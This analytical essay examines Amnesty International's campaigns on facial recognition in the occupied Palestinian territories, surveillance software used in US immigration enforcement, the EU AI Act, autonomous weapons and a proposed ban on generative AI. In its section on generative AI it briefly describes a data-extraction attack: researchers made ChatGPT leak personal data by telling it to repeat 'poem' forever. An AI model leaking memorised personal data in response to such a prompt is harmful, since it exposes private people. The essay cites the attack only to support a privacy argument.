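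The research in the occupied Palestinian territories went furthest, because it described what happened to people after their faces were scanned. Mahmoudi was the lead author of *Automated Apartheid*, according to Just Security's *Matt Mahmoudi*, which also lists him as interim head of the Silicon Valley Initiative that Kleinman once directed. Amnesty interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem. It also verified 39 videos and used testimony from Israeli soldiers, obtained through Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans.

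The UN had recorded facial recognition at Hebron checkpoints by 2019. Amnesty International later identified a system called Red Wolf, which it describes in *Israel/OPT* (2023). A camera at the checkpoint scans a Palestinian's face without consent, and the software compares it with databases that contain only Palestinians. If it finds no match, soldiers refuse passage and the system adds the face to its records. Soldiers may also turn back anyone the army wants to question. Israeli settlers use different roads and do not have to pass through the checkpoints.

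A resident called Eyad said soldiers could tell people their names were not in the database, "and then you're not allowed to pass" to your own house. Soldiers also described Blue Wolf, a phone app that ranked units by how many Palestinians they had registered, with prizes for the highest score.

In East Jerusalem, researchers walked two routes with a 360-degree camera and counted one or two surveillance cameras every five metres. They say they covered ten square kilometres, though the density probably describes the streets they walked better than the whole area. They identified cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese company, and TKH Security, a Dutch one, but could not establish who supplied the facial recognition software. Hikvision did not answer, while TKH said it had no direct business relationship with Israeli security forces and had not dealt with its Israeli distributor for several years.

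Amnesty chose not to contact Israeli officials during the research because of the risk of leaks and the risk to its staff. It wrote to the government on 19 April 2023, less than two weeks before publication, and had received no answer when the report came out. The army later told reporters that it carried out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. In that statement, the army did not dispute Amnesty's description of Red Wolf. It is also hard to see how security alone could explain a database limited to one population, or prizes for adding people to it. Amnesty's argument against accurate identification is strongest here, since a perfect version of Red Wolf would enforce the same restrictions more efficiently.

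### Palantir and Babel Street

In 2025 Amnesty applied similar arguments to software that monitors what people write. It focused on "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department initiative to find and cancel the visas of foreigners, including students who had protested for Palestinian rights. Amnesty International (2025) reported on 21 August that two products, Babel Street's Babel X and Palantir's ImmigrationOS, could automate constant monitoring and assessment of people. It had reviewed public records from the Department of Homeland Security, along with procurement and privacy documents.

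Palantir clearly supplies immigration enforcement, but the evidence linking its ImmigrationOS software to the Catch and Revoke initiative is much weaker. Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025) quotes the description of a $30 million contract, in which the immigration agency ICE asks for software to help it choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country by themselves and organise deportations. The quoted description gives priority to violent criminals, visa overstays and members of criminal organisations, and does not mention students or political speech. Amnesty linked ImmigrationOS to Catch and Revoke because its capabilities "match" those of the initiative, which does not show that officials used it for that purpose.

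Amnesty wrote to Babel Street and Palantir on 10 July 2025. Babel Street did not reply. Palantir replied two weeks later, denying that its product powered the visa initiative or that it violated migrants' rights, according to *Amnesty International Accuses U.S. of Using AI to Monitor Migrants*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. In 2020, Palantir had told Amnesty that it declined contracts with ICE's deportation branch because it shared the concern about serious human rights violations. It does not appear to have explained why that concern no longer applies.

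Erika Guevara-Rosas of Amnesty said the companies should stop their immigration enforcement work unless they could show they were able to use their influence to reduce the harm (CP24, *Rights group says US uses AI to target pro-Palestinian protesters*, 2025). This position is more flexible than Amnesty's July letter, which told Palantir to stop immediately.

### The case for regulated use

Police forces say facial recognition finds people they would otherwise miss. Hyderabad's police commissioner, C.V. Anand, called it a way to watch criminals and suspects, and said officers were not "barging into anybody's house to take pictures". He was responding to a court petition that opposed the technology and said its benefits were unproven, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*. This defence does not address Amnesty's main point, because cameras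 that look for suspects in a street also scan everyone else there.

London's Metropolitan Police has published better evidence, reporting 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. Officers compare faces with a watchlist drawn up for each operation, and the system deletes the data of people who do not match.

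These figures badly weaken the claim that live facial recognition is too inaccurate to use. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, but ten cases are too few to establish whether the system is biased. The benefit is also uncertain, because an arrest may not lead to a conviction and some of the 962 people would have been caught anyway. A fair test would compare these operations with the same number of officers doing ordinary police work.

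The police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest. Whether this is proportionate depends on how much it harms people to have their faces scanned and the data deleted within a second. The harm to most passers-by seems small, and the benefit could be enormous if a scan helps find a kidnapped child. Amnesty's best reply is that facial recognition systems are rarely used only for their original purpose. Indian authorities have used them to identify voters and enforce pandemic rules as well as to look for criminals. That is a good reason for strict limits, but it supports a total ban only if the limits would fail.

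### What the EU decided

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act to ban live facial recognition in public places. Hakobyan welcomed the vote in Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), but wanted the final law to ban development, sale and export too. He also said that Parliament had failed to protect migrants, refugees and asylum seekers. National governments resisted an unconditional ban, and Parliament gave it up in the negotiations that followed.

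| Amnesty's demand | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public places | Bans police use, except to find missing people and certain victims, prevent terrorism or an imminent threat to life, or find suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Ban identification from recorded footage | Allows it as a high-risk use, usually with approval from a court or another authority |
| Protect migrants equally | Classes many border and asylum systems as high-risk, but does not count border controls as public places under the live ban |
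| Ban exports | Contains no export ban |

A country that wants to use the exceptions for live recognition must first pass its own law. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The Act also bans companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage, a practice Amnesty had criticised in New York. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

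Hakobyan rejected the compromise. In Amnesty International's *EU*, he argued that the research in New York, Hyderabad and the Palestinian territories had shown that "no safeguards can prevent" the harm. The research does not show this. Amnesty found that Hyderabad had no law regulating the technology, Hebron was under military occupation, and the New York police would not disclose how they used it. These cases are strong evidence against facial recognition without effective safeguards. To show that safeguards cannot work, Amnesty would need evidence from places that have them, such as European judges approving searches too readily or police ignoring the judges' conditions.

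Amnesty's complaint about exports is more persuasive. In its *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Hakobyan accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard" because European companies could sell abroad what they could not sell at home. If a use is unacceptable in Paris, it is hard to defend selling a system for the same use elsewhere. But an export ban might miss a lot. The Dutch products Amnesty found in East Jerusalem were cameras, which a ban on recognition software would not necessarily cover.

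Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024. The same day, Amnesty International's *EU* (2024) argued that it failed to stop the spread of abusive technologies. According to Amnesty International, Hakobyan said the Act gave "only limited protections" to marginalised people and put the interests of industry and the police first. This criticism is too harsh on the ban on live facial recognition, which prohibits the kind of routine scanning London's police carry out. But it is fair on migration, where people have the least power to challenge a decision and the Act relies mainly on duties for high-risk systems.

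The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties, which cover recorded footage and many border systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the ban on live recognition. If the delay became law in time, most of the Act's protections for migrants do not yet apply.

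Satija made the wider case for binding rules on 10 February 2025, before the AI Action Summit in Paris. In Amnesty International's *Global/France* (2025), she urged governments not to let corporate interests sway them. In a longer version, Amnesty International's *France* (2025), she called civil society's role in the summit "wholly inadequate". Both versions describe her as director of the technology and human rights programme, so she held the post at least ten months before the December 2025 toolkit. After the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) again asked states for binding rules, with clear prohibitions on technologies incompatible with human rights.

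## The calls to prohibit autonomous weapons and some generative AI

Amnesty wants an international ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In May 2026 it also asked governments to prohibit many of the generative AI products that people use every day, including the main chatbots. Ninety-eight governments support the weapons campaign, but the United States and Russia do not. The call to prohibit generative AI products is newer, and its legal argument is much weaker.

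### The case for a weapons treaty

Amnesty joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, in 2013. Abdul Rahim led Amnesty's work on autonomous weapons and sat on the coalition's steering committee, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade. She told the Future of Life Institute that she wanted a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons and to keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack. Under that standard, a person must effectively decide on each use of force. Pressing a button is not enough if the person does not know what the weapon will hit or has no time to stop it.

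Part of the case against autonomous weapons comes from the law of war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and call off an attack if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These judgements depend on context. A weapon might recognise a rifle correctly, but the man holding it could be a shepherd, or a soldier trying to surrender. If the designers did not foresee such a situation, thousands of identical weapons could make the same mistake before anybody noticed.

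It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon unexpectedly kills civilians, its commander may have had good reason to think it would work, and its programmer didn't choose the target. There could be nobody to prosecute, though the state might still owe compensation.

Other campaigners object even to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill somebody, so nobody should die because of its calculation. Abdul Rahim raised this concern in the title of a 2019 article, calling the weaponisation of AI an "existential threat to human rights and dignity".

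Human rights law also covers policing, where the rules on killing are stricter than in war. A soldier in war may lawfully kill an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, and should try peaceful means first. To follow these rules, a police robot would have to determine whether a person was about to kill somebody and whether talking might still work.

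The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons in armed conflict, so even a strong agreement might not cover the police. The talks are also about "lethal" weapons. A police drone that fires tear gas into a crowd could therefore fall outside the rules both because the police use it and because tear gas is not classed as lethal.

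### Why some governments think existing law is enough

Governments that oppose a new treaty point out that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Many states also have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them. American policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Autonomy might save civilians, since a precise weapon does not fire out of panic or revenge. Some defensive systems also have to shoot down missiles faster than a person can react.

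This is a good reply for missile defence, where the target is an object and few civilians are usually nearby, but it is less convincing for weapons that target people. Existing law forbids certain results without specifying how much control a person must keep. An army could let a drone search a city for targets for a week and still claim to obey the law.

A treaty could fix this without banning every autonomous system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended since 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit where and how long others can operate. This approach seems better than a single ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, since governments could argue for years about what "fully" means.

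### Where the UN talks stand

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, a deadline states are about to miss. Delegates were still citing it at a meeting with the chair of the expert group on these weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus, with elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. This meant the states had agreed on some content but not on whether the instrument would be binding. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had accepted a text defining the weapons.

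The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference in November. A few days before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

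On 21 November, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They did not agree that it would be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes reluctance among countries that already have the technology. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing".

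About three-quarters of the participants therefore wanted a binding treaty but could not get one, because the CCW works by consensus. They could negotiate elsewhere. Abdul Rahim's earlier campaign, for the Arms Trade Treaty, offers a precedent. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within days. It entered into force in December 2014. Governments also banned landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW.

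However, such treaties bind only the states that join them. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty and the United States never ratified it. An autonomous weapons treaty that neither country joined would leave much of the problem unsolved, though it could still limit what its members build, buy and export. If the large arms producers still refuse binding rules in 2028, a treaty without them is probably the best result the campaign can get.

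### AI that helps people choose targets

A ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover software, including generative AI, that recommends targets for a person to approve. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), a copy of its May briefing on generative AI, cites reports that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in strikes on Iran. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the company refused to amend these limits, the Pentagon labelled it a "Supply Chain Risk" on 6 March 2026. A company's model can therefore be used in a bombing campaign even if the company refuses to supply autonomous weapons.

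Other companies had relaxed their rules. Amnesty International notes that Meta opened its Llama model to American defence contractors in November 2024, and that Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons a few months later.

On 5 May 2026 Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military use, a subject it had not raised with either company before. OpenAI replied on 12 May, and Amnesty published the response. Anthropic had not replied by then. In April, OpenAI had told Amnesty, in answer to a separate letter about its products, that its policies prohibit uses that interfere with human rights. Such a policy is hard to enforce in classified work, where the company may not be able to see how its customer uses the model.

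On 17 June, a group of organisations and individuals made a much broader demand in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. They asked companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The demand covered large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), remote biometric surveillance and software that generates targets. The signatories said companies that cannot prevent or reduce the risk of abuses should not sign contracts to provide such AI or fulfil existing ones. They named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the suppliers of the US military.

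Their main worry is speed. An officer who has to approve 200 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to check the intelligence behind it. The officer formally makes every decision but has little meaningful control.

However, the signatories also claim that no "technical or procedural fixes" can currently prevent the harm. Some obvious fixes deserve a trial before a complete halt. An army could cap the number of targets per officer, require a second source of evidence for each target and keep records for investigators. A complete halt would also stop uses that might protect people, such as checking a target against a list of hospitals. The signatories have a stronger case where an army refuses to accept limits or let anybody check whether it follows them.

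### The argument of "Unlawful by Design"

Amnesty published its briefing *Unlawful by design* on 27 May 2026. Banerji, head of the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, presented it. In Amnesty International's *Enormous Data Pipelines Powering Major Generative AI Systems* (2026), she called data collection for generative AI systems "one of the most egregious practices among AI companies".

Amnesty looked at the models behind ChatGPT, DALL-E, Gemini, Midjourney, Llama, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek. It did not test them. It compared published research, news reports and the companies' own documents with human rights standards, and it gets from web scraping to a ban in six steps:

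1. Developers train large models on text and images that software copies from the web in bulk. Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages, reportedly supplied up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT.
2. This material includes personal data, such as photographs and social media posts, which the companies use without people's knowledge or consent.
3. People keep a right to privacy over information they have shared in public.
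4. The collection must therefore pass the same test as welfare data and facial recognition, which means it must be necessary and proportionate.
5. Indiscriminate mass collection is never proportionate. It is also unnecessary, since developers can build smaller, specialised models from less data.
6. The violation is therefore part of how companies build these systems, and states should prohibit them.

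The ban would cover "standalone" generative AI, meaning products that companies sell solely for generating text, images, audio or video. Amnesty excludes generative features in larger products, such as an optional writing assistant in a word processor.

It wrote to ten companies before publication, and five replied:

| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excludes sources that gather large amounts of personal data, and trains its models not to answer requests for private information |
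| Meta | Cited its human rights commitments and sent links, but had no time to answer each point |
| Microsoft | Hired an outside firm to assess the human rights impact of its generative AI, and aims to be "water positive" by 2030 |
| Amazon | Assessed its cloud business in 2025, and says its data centres in Querétaro, Mexico, do not need a continuous supply of cooling water |
| Intel | Holds customers to its standards but may not control every use of its products |
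| Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI, VMware | None |

Amnesty wrote to Microsoft and Amazon about the environment and to Intel about discrimination, so only OpenAI and Meta were answering the main charge. Amnesty did not verify OpenAI's claims and said they did not directly affect its findings. They should affect the findings, because the full briefing defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". If OpenAI's filters work well, its scraping might not meet that definition.

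Amnesty International's press release omits these words, so any bulk collection of training data from the web would count. A developer could keep its chatbot under the longer definition by properly removing personal data, but under the shorter one it would have to start again, even if it had scraped only physics papers.

The limited public reaction to the briefing has also touched on the breadth of the ban. In an online discussion of *Unlawful by design*, one anonymous commenter defended Amnesty by saying that its full sentence is "much more qualified" than the summary. *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights*, in London Freelance Branch's newsletter for freelance journalists, welcomed the recommendations because they "align very closely with our interests". Neither the commenter nor the newsletter examined the legal argument.

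### Is it unlawful to scrape public posts?

Amnesty is right about the third step. The 2018 UN statement it used against facial recognition also says that sharing information publicly "does not render its substance unprotected". But that statement was about government surveillance, which governments may still be able to justify. The treaty Amnesty relies on, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds states rather than companies. States must regulate how companies collect personal data, so in practice the answer usually depends on data protection law.

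European data protection law allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that requires the data and is not outweighed by the rights of the people concerned. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest in some cases. It added that unlawful training could make the later use of a model unlawful too. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta already held those posts, so the ruling is only partial guidance on scraping other people's websites.

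Other decisions have gone against the developers. In January 2024 Italy's regulator accused OpenAI of breaking data protection law, and that December it fined the company €15 million. OpenAI challenged the decision in court. Poland has opened an investigation. Amnesty International also cites a Munich court's finding that OpenAI's models had memorised and reproduced song lyrics, but that was a copyright case and has little bearing on privacy.

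The authorities have therefore neither approved scraping in general nor banned it. They ask what a company collected, why it needed the data and how it protected people. Amnesty tries to avoid these questions by holding that indiscriminate mass collection is never proportionate, a disputed premise it also uses against facial recognition. The premise is harder to defend for language models, which mostly learn how words go together, than for facial recognition databases, which exist to identify people. Search engines also copy billions of public pages without asking everyone named in them, and Amnesty does not call for a ban on search.

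Amnesty could answer that a search engine can remove a link, but removing one person's data from a trained model is very hard. It could add that models sometimes repeat what they have memorised. In December 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal data by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever. These problems are serious, but they are clearer arguments for strict filtering, tests for leaks and a right to compensation than for prohibition.

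The claim that smaller models are an alternative also needs more evidence. Amnesty describes them as more accurate and often built on local or industry-specific data. That may be true for a narrow task, but a small model cannot do everything a large one can, and developers often train small models on scraped text as well. Apertus, a Swiss model from 2025, is a better example for Amnesty's purposes. Its developers used text from the web but respected website owners' refusals and filtered out personal data. This suggests that the source of the data matters more than the model's size.

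### Chatbots, office programs and older models

Limiting the ban to standalone products does not fit the argument. If a company violates people's privacy when it collects the training data, the violation has already happened by the time anybody decides how to sell the model. Yet a government that followed Amnesty's recommendation would ban a chatbot and allow the same model inside a word processor. This would not make anybody's data safer, and it would give an advantage to companies that already sell office software.

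The limit may be there for practical reasons, since standalone products are easier to identify and banning every program with a generative feature would disrupt far more people's work. But it would make more sense to regulate the training itself, whatever product it leads to. Amnesty takes this approach when it recommends that companies stop scraping personal data without consent, with no exception for office software.

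Amnesty's other objections do even less to justify a ban on scraping. A model trained entirely on licensed text could be just as biased and use as much electricity and water. Much of the evidence on censorship concerns social media moderation, where AI is a feature of a larger service and falls outside Amnesty's definition. The evidence on freedom of thought is more relevant to chatbots. The Dutch data protection authority found that chatbots gave distorted voting advice, underrepresenting centrist parties and steering users towards the far right or the green-labour alliance. That is a good reason to keep chatbots from giving voting advice, but not to ban scraping.

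Many of the models in the briefing are also old. Its most detailed figures on training data are for GPT-3, which powered the first public version of ChatGPT in 2022, and Google's LaMDA, a predecessor of Gemini. Amnesty International acknowledges that the composition of GPT-5's training data is unknown, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.

This hardly affects the privacy argument, since Amnesty objects to a practice that very probably continues with newer models. It matters more for the evidence on leaks and bias, because developers may have fixed some old faults and introduced new ones. It also makes OpenAI's claim about excluding personal data harder to judge, because outsiders cannot check the filters on a dataset the company keeps secret. The transparency law Amnesty demands would help, and it has a better chance than the ban, since the EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish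 a summary of their training data. But a summary will not show whether a particular person's posts are in the data, so regulators would need access to the datasets themselves.
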